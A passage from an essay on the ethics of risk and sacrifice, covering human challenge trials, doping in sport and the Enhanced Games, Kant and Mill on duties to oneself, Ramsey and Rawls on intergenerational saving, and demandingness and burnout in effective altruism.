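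Taken literally, the quoted words would conflict with the Declaration's clear permission for research on healthy volunteers. They would rule out almost any study that does not benefit its participants, since even giving a blood sample sets back someone's interests slightly. A more plausible reading is that researchers may ask people to accept some risk for the sake of knowledge, but may not impose it on them just because the knowledge is worth having. This reading does not settle how much risk researchers may ask people to accept. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* calls it an open question what makes a risk unacceptable when it is proportionate to the expected benefit and researchers have reduced it as far as they can.

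The question arises most clearly in *human challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The philosopher Hans Jonas worried that any experiment on a person might treat her as a "thing", because it requires her body but not her abilities as an agent. According to *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, he thought only highly voluntary consent could prevent this.

Britain ran a challenge trial with the COVID-19 virus in 2021, mainly to find a safe dose for infecting people in such studies. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers enrolled 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 with no history of infection or vaccination, after screening them for known risk factors with blood tests, chest X-rays and checks of the heart and lungs. Each volunteer received a measured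 dose of the virus in the nose and spent at least 14 days in quarantine, where staff took swabs twice a day. Six also received an antiviral drug as a precaution. An ethics committee had approved the plan, and an independent board assessed the data. The volunteers were paid up to £4,565 for their time and inconvenience, a sum based partly on the national living wage.

Two volunteers caught the virus between screening and the start of the trial, which left 34. Of these, 18 developed a sustained infection. One had no symptoms, the others were mildly ill, and nobody needed extra oxygen. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk about the trial by Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London. The volunteers stayed in negative-pressure rooms, which protect outsiders by stopping air from leaking out. Nearly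 all those infected lost their sense of smell, but it had returned or greatly improved within six months. The trial also showed when rapid tests detect an infection, which influenced British policy on how often people should test themselves.

The volunteers also did eleven short computer tests of memory, reaction time and planning, before the infection and for a year afterwards. The infected volunteers were still scoring lower than the uninfected ones at the final visit. Trender and colleagues had expected them to do worse while ill and to have recovered by the end of the year. The average gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, measured against a large reference population. None reported lasting problems with their thinking, although the researchers did not ask about this specifically. The groups were small, and nobody knows whether the difference matters in daily life.

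So people who had volunteered for a short illness may have suffered a small, lasting harm that the researchers did not expect. This does not make their consent invalid, because people can agree to an uncertain risk as long as someone tells them how uncertain it is. But researchers can tell volunteers only what they know themselves, and they run trials because there are things they do not know. The power to withdraw is also limited. A volunteer who changes her mind on the third day can refuse further tests, but she still has the virus and could infect others if she went home.

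An unexpected harm to volunteers can also serve a trial's purpose. In a dengue trial that Kalimuddin and colleagues describe, researchers infected volunteers who had earlier received an experimental vaccine. The vaccinated volunteers became more ill than the unvaccinated ones. This was bad for them but very useful to the research, because it warned researchers about the vaccine before it reached the public.

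### Whether any risk is too high

Challenge trials have a good safety record. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 trials between 1980 and 2021, with more than 15,000 participants. The review found 24 reports of serious adverse events and no reports of death or permanent damage. But a future epidemic might give researchers reason to run a much more dangerous trial, and some people would volunteer for it.

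Chappell argues in *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021) that there is no absolute upper limit on the risk research volunteers may take. He thinks public policy should promote the overall good and respect people's choices about their own lives. These values can conflict, but if an informed volunteer wants to take part and the knowledge is worth more than the risk, letting her do so serves both.

Segal and Wendler imagine a study that this view might have to allow. Ten competent adults each face a 50 per cent risk of death, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. On average, five of the volunteers would die. If each would otherwise have lived another 50 years, that is a loss of 250 years of life. Because the chance of success is only 1 in 10,000, the improvement would have to be worth 2.5 million years of life to match that loss. If 100 million people have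 the illness, about nine extra days each would be enough. Segal and Wendler think the study would be wrong anyway, mainly because of what it does to the ten.

They explain this by arguing that consent itself has limits. They don't appeal to public trust in medicine, as some writers do, because then the study might be acceptable if researchers kept it secret. A person's consent cannot make it permissible for someone else to enslave her, or to play Russian roulette with a gun at her head. One explanation they offer is that people are better off without an unlimited power to consent. People make mistakes, so that power would sometimes lead to disaster, and it would hardly ever do them any good.

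Their other explanation is that respecting someone means giving proper weight to all her important interests, including her interests in staying alive and in making her own decisions. Either explanation still allows people to agree to bad bargains and to substantial sacrifices for others. For example, Segal and Wendler think a healthy adult can consent to a kidney biopsy for research because its risk of death is roughly comparable to that of donating a kidney, which people are already allowed to do.

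Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues report that the bioethicist David Resnik, after comparing research with other risky activities, suggests a limit of a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Such comparisons depend heavily on what one counts. An American's chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 95 over a lifetime, but only about 1 in 300,000 on an ordinary car ride. *Towards identifying an upper limit of risk*, which defends a limit, points out a different problem with comparisons to heroic work, which is that the usual examples bring more certain benefits and more public esteem than research does. Unlike a firefighter who can see the person in danger, a volunteer infected for a study may never learn whether she helped anybody.

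A limit seems easier to defend as a rule for researchers than as a claim about what consent can do. A committee cannot tell which volunteers have thought carefully and which are in despair, so it makes sense to turn down some studies. But suppose an epidemic is killing thousands of people a day, and a volunteer who understands the odds agrees to a 5 per cent risk of death in a trial that would probably end it. A committee might still reasonably refuse her, but it is harder to believe that a doctor who went ahead would wrong her as he would if she had never agreed.

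### Two athletes and a drug

In competitive sport, athletes' choices put pressure on other athletes, which can give people a reason to restrict a harm even if each of them would consent to it. Research volunteers usually do not put such pressure on one another.

Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 10 points. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5 points on average. A drug guarantees victory over a rival who has not taken it, but reduces its user's health by 3 points. If both athletes take it, their chances are even again, but each has lost 3 points of health.

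| | Rival stays clean | Rival takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete stays clean** | 5 each | Athlete 0, rival 7 |
| **Athlete takes the drug** | Athlete 7, rival 0 | 2 each |

The athlete does better by taking the drug whether her rival stays clean (7 rather than 5) or takes it too (2 rather than 0). The rival can reason in the same way, so they both take it and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each if both had stayed clean. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

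If the prize is *P* and the drug does *c* in harm to an athlete's health, each athlete does better by taking it whenever *c* is less than *P*/2. That threshold is 5 for a prize of 10 and 50 for a prize of 100. Bigger prizes can therefore make athletes willing to accept more harm without leaving them any better off on balance.

With ten equal athletes, not everyone would take the drug, but the result is worse. If all ten stay clean, each expects 1 point. A single user would get 7, so others would follow. Once three are using it, each expects a third of the prize minus 3, which is a third of a point, and a fourth would lose by joining them. The other seven have no chance of winning. The ten athletes now have a total of 1 point instead of 10.

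In the two-athlete example, nobody deceives or threatens anyone, and both athletes may agree to take the drug knowing its risks. But each agrees given that the other may take it, and both would prefer a contest in which neither does. A ban gives them something they both want and cannot get by choosing separately. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in 1973 about ice hockey players, who went without helmets because their opponents did, though many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

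The ban has to work, but it need not work perfectly. Suppose a test catches a user with probability *q*, and the only penalty is that a clean rival gets the prize. Against a clean rival, a user expects 10(1 − *q*) − 3 points, which is less than the 5 she would get by staying clean once *q* is above 0.2. A test that catches more than one user in five is therefore enough. (It is also enough against a rival who takes the drug, if nobody gets the prize when both are caught.)

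Defenders of liberty object that real athletes do not all have the same preferences. A swimmer may care so much about how fast a human can swim that she would take the drug even if she were the only competitor. A ban gives her nothing she wants, and restricts what she does with her own body for the sake of her rivals. The argument for a ban also seems to apply to more than drugs. If we replace "takes the drug" with "trains twice as hard", the table can stay the same, yet few people want to ban hard training.

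Part of the reply about training is that sports do sometimes limit it. American college sport, for example, restricts weekly practice during the season. Training also makes athletes better at something they may value, whereas the table includes only prizes and health. That assumption suits people engaged in achievement play, who compete to win, because if both take the drug, each still wins half the time. But it leaves out what matters to someone who wants to find out how fast a human can go, since two drugged swimmers may both swim faster than two clean ones.

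The objection about the swimmer has no complete answer while there is only one competition. If there are two, those who want the drugs can race one another and leave everyone else alone.

### The Enhanced Games

Forty-two athletes competed in swimming, athletics and weightlifting at the first Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. The Games allow drugs that other competitions ban, which the founder, Aron D'Souza, presented as a matter of individual freedom. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) reports that he also promised to break world records and "redefine human limits". Muller's *Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that, according to the organisers, 38 of the athletes had taken drugs such as testosterone and other steroids for eight weeks under medical supervision. Winning an event paid $250,000, and beating a world record paid a $1 million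 bonus.

Only one athlete in the 22 events beat a record. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50-metre freestyle in 20.81 seconds, against the official record of 20.88. He was also wearing a type of swimsuit that the Olympics have long banned, so his time may not be due to the drugs alone. The British swimmer Ben Proud, who had taken several substances, missed the 50-metre butterfly record by 0.05 seconds.

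The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reports that three athletes who described themselves as clean won their events. In the table, a clean athlete always loses to a drugged one, but the table assumes that the athletes are equally good. The clean winners in Las Vegas may have been better than their rivals even without drugs. One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, is a former world champion. He won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, well short of his best of 9.76. We can therefore learn little from the results about how much the drugs help, but they do show that a clean athlete can sometimes win.

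They also do not show how much harm the drugs did. According to Muller, health experts had warned that several of the substances could have "life-shortening and fatal consequences". The organisers replied that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved every drug. But the agency approves drugs for particular medical uses, and a risk that is acceptable in treating a disease may not be acceptable in making a healthy swimmer faster. Any lasting damage may take years to appear.

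Nobody has to enter a separate competition, but how far that answers the worry about pressure depends on how much the money attracts people who would rather stay clean. *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid* (Stewart, 2026) reports that Armstrong, who swam at the Games without drugs, said eight national-team swimmers, including Olympic champions, had since asked him how to enter. They may well want to race clean too. But if drugged entrants start to win nearly everything, those who come for the money will face the choice in the table.

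Some philosophers think that willing participants and good pay are not enough to justify a dangerous event. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* argues that a study or job with significant physical risk must have social value beyond satisfying ordinary preferences, including the preference for money. The British COVID-19 trial easily meets this requirement, because it helped people know when to test themselves. The Enhanced Games have a weaker case, because the parent company sells many of the drugs to the public, so the races also serve as advertising, and official sport does not recognise the one record. But the requirement may also rule out much of professional boxing, if a crowd's enjoyment is only an ordinary preference.

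### Duties to oneself

Suppose a runner trains alone, with no prize or sponsor, and knowingly ruins her knee to reach a bigger total. She has not deceived or pressured anyone. Some people would say only that she was foolish, while others would say she owed herself better treatment.

Immanuel Kant firmly held the second opinion. His principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means also applies to how people treat themselves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he condemns a man who has himself castrated to make an easier living as a singer, and even someone who gives away or sells a tooth to be transplanted into another person's mouth. He does allow a person to have a diseased limb amputated to save their life. The difference is that the singer treats his body as a tool for earning money, whereas the patient gives up part of his body to preserve himself.

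Athletes who damage their health for a prize seem rather like Kant's singer. Research volunteers are harder to classify. Kant's ban on giving away a tooth seems to rule out donating a kidney to one's sister, which is difficult to accept. But he leaves some cases open, such as whether a person may be inoculated against smallpox, which in his day meant risking death to gain protection from the disease. A volunteer in a challenge trial takes a similar risk, but mostly for other people's benefit.

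Kant saw a difficulty in the idea of a duty to oneself. If I owe you money, you can release me from the debt. If I owe something to myself, I am apparently both the debtor and the person who can cancel the debt, so I am never really bound. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued from this that there are no duties to oneself. Kant had answered the difficulty by distinguishing a human being as a creature with desires from the same human being as a free and rational agent. The creature cannot release herself from what she owes to the agent. This answer is hard to assess without accepting much of the rest of Kant's philosophy.

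In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared a person's future self to another person, and thought it wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to somebody else. A runner of thirty can accept the harm to her knee for herself, but the woman she will be at sixty has not been asked and will have to live with it, though she may be glad that she ran.

John Stuart Mill took a different view in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force or pressure against someone only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Friends may argue with the runner, beg her to stop, and think less of her judgement if she goes on, but they may not lock up her shoes. Mill thought a "duty to oneself" meant prudence, or else self-respect and self-development, and that nobody has to answer to others for any of these.

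Mill and Kant are closer in practice than this suggests. Kant treats duties to oneself as matters of virtue, which no state can enforce, so he would not have wanted the state to stop the runner either. They disagree about whether she has done wrong, and Kant's view has the advantage of explaining why she might feel ashamed as well as sorry. But it also condemns some people who have thought carefully about what their bodies are for and disagree with him.

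Mill limits what people can consent to. He thinks the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller would be using his freedom to give it up for good. He also allows a passer-by to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and the man knows about it, he may decide for himself. So someone who has seen the runner's scan may hold her back until she has seen it too.

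Mill's principle also does not rule out a ban on drugs in sport. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he imagines that all factory workers would be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten for the same pay, but that each could earn more by working ten while the others worked nine. A law might then be needed to give effect to the workers' own wishes, not to overrule them. A ban on drugs could do the same for the two athletes, who are in the same position.

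Mill's principle also protects the runner only while she harms no one else. He says that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family deserves punishment for failing them, not for the extravagance. If the runner has small children who need her to carry them upstairs, damage to her knee harms them too.

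## Sacrifice by some for the good of others

Other people's needs can give a runner a reason to wear out her knee, just as her children's needs can give her a reason to protect it. The sponsored club runs for the sake of sick children, so its members' injuries need not defeat its purpose. Alexander Herzen thought that the revolutionaries of his time had taken this kind of reasoning much too far. He was in Paris in June 1848, when the army crushed a workers' rising, and he sympathised with the workers. But in *From the Other Shore* (1850) he attacked the idea that living people should sacrifice themselves for the progress of mankind.

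### A floor for others to dance on

One chapter of the book is a dialogue in which a young man says that progress binds history into a single aim. An older man asks him who, then, people are working for. In a passage quoted in *Alexander Herzen’s radical liberalism*, the older man compares progress to Moloch, a god of human sacrifice, who backs away as the workers approach and tells them that all will be beautiful after their death. He asks whether the young man wants to condemn everyone alive to be caryatids, the carved women who serve as columns in Greek temples, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Because progress is infinite, he says, as much of it always lies ahead as at the beginning. He calls an infinitely remote end a trap and says that a real end must be nearer, and ought to be at least "the labourer's wage, or pleasure in the work done."

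Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, warns against simply identifying the older man with Herzen. But Isaiah Berlin, who wrote an introduction to *From the Other Shore*, read it as mainly an attack on sacrificing people to abstractions such as Equality, Humanity and Progress.

The older man objects that the end never arrives and that the people who labour for it should get something now.

Progress usually does people some good along the way, so it matters less that the end never arrives than it would if nobody benefited until then. The men who dug a city's sewers in the 1860s may have left mankind with as much to do as ever, but because of their work fewer of the children born there died of cholera.

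The complaint is fairer against a goal whose benefits all come at the end. If a party asks for one generation of hunger to build a perfect society, and each generation finds that the perfect society is still a generation away, the hunger has achieved nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) attributes an exact economic example of this trap to David Gale. An endless series of generations has to share a cake that never goes stale. A slice does more good to people who have had little cake than to people who have had a lot, so moving some from a generation with more to one with less always improves an unequal division. Only an equal division can't be improved this way. A planner who keeps improving the division therefore moves towards an equal one, which is the worst possible because one cake shared equally among infinitely many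 generations gives each of them nothing.

The complaint about the labourers applies even when the goal is not infinitely distant. If the ballroom opens in fifty years and the dancing is splendid, the caryatids will still have spent their lives holding up the floor. Herzen admired the Russian *artels*, associations of builders, carpenters and other workers who joined together for a year or so, then divided what they had produced according to the work each had done. Such builders could put up a house that would outlast them without spending their lives solely for the benefit of others.

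However, the older man does not say how large the wage should be, and some people want neither wages nor pleasure. Someone who nurses cholera patients without pay and hates the work may have decided that somebody has to do it. It would be odd to tell her she has fallen into a trap. His complaint is more convincing as a limit on what others may ask of her than on what she may give.

### How much one generation should save

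A country that spends more on railways and schools has less to spend on food, so its people have to decide how much to go without for the sake of those who come later. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out an answer in 1928. He gave later people's well-being the same weight as that of people alive now, and called it "ethically indefensible" to count it for less.

In a simple version of his model, the population stays the same and a country earns a constant return *r* on its capital *K*, so its income is *rK*. People consume part of the income and invest the rest, which adds to the capital. They want the greatest total well-being over all time. An extra pound does less for people the more they already consume. If consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra pound falls by about *η* (eta) per cent. When *η* is 2, doubling people's consumption makes an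 extra pound worth a quarter as much to them.

1. Under the best plan, moving a pound of consumption from this year to next cannot increase the total well-being. A pound invested now becomes 1 + *r* pounds next year, so the value of an extra pound has to be falling at a rate of about *r*.
2. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the value of an extra pound falls at a rate *ηg*. So *ηg* = *r*, and consumption grows at *r*/*η*.
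3. Capital has to grow at that rate too. If it grew more slowly than consumption it would run out, and if it always grew faster, people would be piling up wealth that nobody ever used.
4. If people save a share *s* of their income, they invest *srK*, so capital grows at a rate *sr*. This has to equal *r*/*η*, so *s* = 1/*η*.

People should therefore save half their income if *η* is 2, and two-thirds if it is 1.5, whatever the return on saving. The return doesn't affect the share in this model because two effects cancel out: a higher return means each pound saved produces more, but it also makes later people richer, so they need the extra money less.

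Suppose the return is 5 per cent, *η* is 1.5 and the country starts with an income of 100. Its people save 67 and live on 33. After about 33 years their successors consume 100, which the first people could have consumed themselves if they had saved nothing. After a century people consume about 900. The first people's loss from saving a pound is balanced by their successors' gain, because after 33 years the pound has grown to about five pounds, while people are three times as rich and each pound is worth about a fifth as much to them.

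In Ramsey's model, saving brings large benefits, and people begin to enjoy them within a lifetime. But the people who make the greatest sacrifices are the poorest who will ever live, and they go without for the sake of people far richer than themselves. Smaller values of *η* make this worse. If *η* were 1, the formula would require every generation to save its whole income, so nobody would ever consume anything.

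The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, reported estimates of 1.5 or less for *η*. He called the resulting saving rate of two-thirds or more an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey had remarked that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming*, Arrow (1999) called this the weak Koopmans argument, after the economist Tjalling Koopmans. The strong argument resembles the earlier case of the research team whose discovery had so many users that the benefits to them outweighed any injury. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit of income it gives up brings a small benefit to each of infinitely many later generations. Together, those benefits outweigh any finite loss, so however much the first generation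 gives, short of its whole income, it ought to give more.

Arrow thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but he found these demands harder to accept than some discounting of later people's well-being. He tentatively suggested a rate of about 1 per cent a year. In the simple model with a discount rate *ρ*, the share saved becomes (*r* − *ρ*)/(*ηr*), so a rate of 1 per cent reduces saving in the example only from 67 to 53 per cent. Reducing it to 20 per cent requires a discount rate of 3.5 per cent. That rate treats people harshly for being born late, because the well-being of someone living a century from now then counts for about 3 per cent as much as that of someone living today.

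Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, see no good reason to give less weight to one of two lives that differ only in when they start. They would discount later lives only for the chance that humanity dies out first. They also suspect that, at least for climate change, the sacrifices will be smaller than Arrow feared, because clean energy has become much cheaper. Ramsey's model leaves out technical progress. If inventions will make later people richer anyway, there is less reason to go without for them.

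Arrow also had the better idea that each generation may give its own well-being extra weight while treating all later generations alike. He quoted the rabbi Hillel, who asked who would be for him if he were not for himself, and who he would be if he were not for others. Since each generation controls only its own saving and has to guess what the next will do, Arrow treated the decision as a game between generations. He found that the outcome looks much as if people were discounting the future at a steady rate, although no generation is doing so.

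This gives a better reason for refusing to save two-thirds of one's income. The people who refuse can point out that they would have to live on the remaining third, without claiming that their great-grandchildren matter less. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, considers a related defence of discounting, that a generation may favour those closest to it, much as people favour their relatives. He finds it most convincing for decisions that concern the whole world.

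### Rawls on when saving may stop

Herzen elsewhere called human development a kind of chronological unfairness, because later people profit from the labour of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices. Kant was also troubled that generations should labour on a building in which only the last would live. In the 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considers these feelings natural but misplaced. He argues that because benefits can only pass forwards in time, that fact is neither just nor unjust, though the way institutions deal with it can be.

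To find a fair rate of saving, Rawls imagines people choosing a rule without knowing which generation they belong to. They care about their descendants, and they must choose a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. So they would want every generation to save something, but they would not demand much from poor societies, since theirs might be one.

The resulting savings rate starts low, rises as a society gets richer and saving becomes less of a hardship, and falls to zero once the society can support just institutions and everyone can exercise the basic liberties. After that, people only have to preserve what they have. Rawls writes, "We are not bound to go on maximizing indefinitely." He adds that a just society need not be very wealthy, and that beyond some point more wealth is probably a hindrance. He thinks people want meaningful work in free association with one another,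 which is close to what Herzen's older man asks for.

Under Ramsey's rule, people living on 33 must save the same two-thirds of their income as people living on 930. Rawls rejects discounting later lives as firmly as Ramsey did. He avoids this result instead by giving saving a purpose that people can achieve, as Aristotle did for wealth by tying it to the needs of a household.

The first generation is still a problem for Rawls, because it saves but inherits nothing. He concedes that everyone gains from the saving rule "except possibly the first". He can say that the first generation's members would have agreed to the rule if they had not known their place in history. But they do know it, so this argument may not comfort them much.

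A society with just institutions may still have a great deal of cancer. On Rawls's view, its members may save towards a cure if they wish, but they do not owe this to later generations as a matter of justice. A utilitarian would object that this leaves many people to die of a disease their grandparents could have prevented.

### What one person has to give

Similar questions arise for one person with a salary and some free time. The philosopher Peter Singer raised them in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", when millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. His argument goes roughly as follows.

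1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
3. By giving to famine relief, well-off people can prevent such suffering and death, and lose only things of much less importance.
4. So they ought to give.

Singer supports the second premise with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer thinks it makes no difference if the child is thousands of miles away, or if plenty of other people could help but don't.

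Singer concludes that people ought to give until giving more would harm them as much as it would help the recipients. In the sponsored club's figures, a runner reaches that point at 150 kilometres a week, where she loses 18 points by running another kilometre and the patients gain 18. He also offers a milder principle, under which people have to give up only things of no moral significance. Most well-off people would still have to give away far more than they do.

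In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams made the best-known objection to demands like this. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George strongly opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably work much harder at it. So George's family and the world would both seem better off if he accepted.

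Williams thinks George should refuse. His main objection is that a utilitarian, even one who counts George's distress, asks people to drop any commitment they have built their lives around as soon as dropping it would produce more good overall. Whether it would depends partly on what other people do, so George would have to give up his deepest conviction because a rival is enthusiastic about weapons. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

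George might be well paid and in better health in the laboratory, but the job would harm his integrity, because he would be doing work he thinks wrong on the grounds that someone else would do more harm in his place. Williams did not believe that integrity should always take priority. In his other famous case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one, and otherwise a captain's men will shoot all twenty. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, but he disliked how obvious a utilitarian would find that answer.

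The objection also protects some commitments that don't deserve protection, since a slave-owner may have built his life around his plantation. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against Williams by stressing how closely people's lives are connected. He says any project depends on countless other people, most of whom have much harder jobs than writing philosophy. If so, being asked to give up part of a project for their sake seems less like an interruption from strangers, though George would still not find it easy to work on nerve gas.

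### A permission to stop

Scheffler's prerogative lets people give their own lives and projects extra weight. Suppose a runner in the sponsored club may count her own gains and losses three times over. At 90 kilometres a week, one more kilometre would leave her 6 points worse off and the patients 18 points better off. Her loss, tripled, equals their gain, so she may stop there. She is 270 points better off than if she had never run, and the patients gain 1,620. If she may count her own gains and losses nine times over, she may stop at 70 kilometres.

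She may also carry on to 150 if she wants to, because Scheffler's prerogative permits people to do less than the most good but does not require it. The prerogative also gives weight to other people's needs, since she may not stop at 60 just because that suits her best, unless there is no limit on the weight she may give her own interests. But Scheffler does not say what that weight should be, and in practice nearly everything depends on it.

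Shelly Kagan pointed out in 1984 that the prerogative may permit too much. If someone may keep £10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, the same weighting seems to let her kill a stranger to get £10,000. To avoid this, Scheffler would need to add a constraint against doing harm, and he had found such constraints paradoxical. The prerogative alone therefore lets a runner refuse a demand for more kilometres, but it may also permit a captain to force her to run them for his own benefit.

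Susan Wolf raised a different doubt in her 1982 essay "Moral Saints". She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. She thinks a saint's life would be strangely barren. A saint who is always feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. He can't let himself care much about cooking, and he may be too nice to enjoy a cruel joke.

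Wolf's moral saint need not be miserable. One type, whom she calls the Loving Saint, finds all his happiness in other people's, so he may feel that he has lost nothing. But Wolf argues that people rightly admire and value much in a life besides its moral goodness. She thinks it isn't always unreasonable to be less moral than one could be, though she doesn't conclude that morality should ask for less. On her view, Singer could be right about what morality asks without that settling how people should live.

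### Commitments that do the most good

A maximiser can reply that people who try to do the most good at every moment will not succeed. In "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984), Peter Railton describes John, who looks after his wife Anne very well. When a friend admires this, John explains that he knows her needs better than anyone else does, so he can do a lot of good by meeting them. Anne is understandably hurt.

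Railton contrasts him with Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda and travels to see her when she is low. The fare could have gone to a charity that digs wells. Juan goes because he loves her, but if asked whether he should, he can say that the world is better for having marriages like theirs. Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*, who seldom calculates but would change how he lives if he came to believe it was not morally defensible.

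On this view, a particular visit to Linda may be wrong because the well would have done more good, but Juan may still be right to be the kind of husband who goes. A husband who could always stay away when that would do more good would probably love her less, and might do less good over a lifetime. Similarly, a runner may help the hospital most if she also loves music and goes home when her foot hurts.

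This is a better reply to Wolf than to Williams. It explains why a maximiser might play the oboe, but the justification for George's conviction would still depend on whether people with such convictions do the most good. It also does not settle how much a maximiser must give up. The most useful way to live may include a marriage and one evening of music a week, but not a second child or a house with a garden. How much it includes depends on facts about poverty and human endurance that Juan does not control.

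A maximiser can also complain that these objections are one-sided. Williams describes what George would lose, and Wolf describes the novels that a saint leaves unread, but neither says as much about the people who go without help. Smart, in his half of the book with Williams, similarly says that deontologists risk heartlessness if they prefer following a rule to preventing avoidable suffering. A parent whose child needs a £5 medicine might make the same complaint about a stranger who works on their tennis backhand instead of helping.

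The charge is hardest to answer when helping requires little sacrifice. In notes on effective altruism, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2022) retells Singer's account of Zell Kravinsky, who gave away most of a $45 million fortune and then donated a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky put the risk of dying from the operation at 1 in 4,000 and said that refusing would have meant valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. By that reasoning, someone who used Scheffler's prerogative to give her own life a thousand times the weight of a stranger's would still have to donate.

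The calculation assumes that the stranger would otherwise die, and it leaves out the pain and the weeks of recovery. It also leaves out Nielsen's concern. He admires such donors but thinks that giving up a kidney would violate his sense of his own body too deeply. Someone can decline for that reason without thinking his life is worth 4,000 others, but he has to admit that his reluctance may leave someone else much worse off.

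### Worn down by doing good

People who try to do as much good as possible sometimes wear themselves out. Karnofsky, as described earlier, worried that maximising would make effective altruists worse friends and less honest, while Nielsen worries that it harms the altruists themselves. He quotes Nick Cammarata, a former effective altruist who in 2016 could not buy dinner without converting the price into a fraction of a life that a donation might have saved. Cammarata called this his "death counter", and most effective altruists he mentioned it to at the time thought it was reasonable.

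Julia Wise, an early effective altruist, decided that it would be immoral for her to have children, because they would take too much of the time and money she could give away. When her father said that this did not sound likely to make her happy, she answered, "My happiness is not the point." Later she realised the decision was making her miserable. She and her husband concluded they could afford a child and still give plenty. They also began to decide their donations six months ahead and to treat the rest of their money as their own, so she no longer had to weigh buying an ice cream against paying for a vaccination.

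Singer tells this story with approval. Wise suspects that she is more use to the world contented than she would be as a "broken-down altruist", and Singer suggests that altruists who grow bitter should ask whether what they are doing is really for the best. This puts Railton's reply into practice and resembles the hospital's reason for keeping its runners fit. The reasoning protects Wise only as long as her happiness makes her more useful, so if she could have been a little more useful miserable, it would imply that she should stay miserable.

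Nielsen therefore thinks Singer gives the wrong reason for stopping. He thinks people should care for their children because the children are theirs, and that living by one principle of doing the most good is the wrong way to live, whatever it achieves. He does not think exceptions solve the problem, because each person then has to work out where the exceptions end. Cammarata's trouble was that he had to argue with himself every time he bought dinner.

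Wise and her husband's budget seems a better answer than Nielsen allows. It is a stopping point of the kind Simon recommended, and it replaces hundreds of decisions a year with two. But using a budget does not settle how much to give. Bernadette Young, another effective altruist, was happy to give half her income over her life. She thought that going without a child to raise this to 55 per cent would be a greater sacrifice than all the rest of her giving. Most people could not feel the difference between 50 and 55 per cent so clearly, because they are not choosing between money and a child.

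Nielsen also describes a weaker kind of effective altruism, in which people give perhaps a tenth of their income and choose carefully where it goes. He quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who argues that a movement that asks only this offers no new moral insight, since every decent person already tries to make things better. He partly agrees, but adds that effective altruists have built institutions that do a lot of good. Many people pursuing a modest goal for forty years may well achieve more than they would by pursuing an extreme one and abandoning it at age thirty.

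Cammarata's and Wise's stories come from the movement's earlier years, but similar ones still appear. *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, collects sixteen podcast guests' accounts of their mental health. One guest describes how guilt and shame became his biggest source of suffering, and another discusses how treating life as something to optimise can distort a person's sense of worth. The forum post *My Model Of EA Burnout* suggests that people burn out when they serve the values they think they should have and neglect those they actually have, such as beauty, comfort and novelty.

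The people who gave these accounts had a reason to talk about the subject, so we can't tell from them how common such suffering is or whether the goal causes it. People who are already prone to guilt may be especially drawn to a demanding movement, and some of them might have been as unhappy in another career. But in several of the stories the goal shapes what people feel guilty about, and Wise, at least, felt better once she had put a limit on the goal.

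### Permitted, required and imposed

Berlin described the doctrine that Herzen attacked as a duty to offer up "oneself—or others" to a cause. Sacrificing others is very different from sacrificing oneself. Kravinsky gave up his own kidney, but nobody could reasonably have taken it from him.

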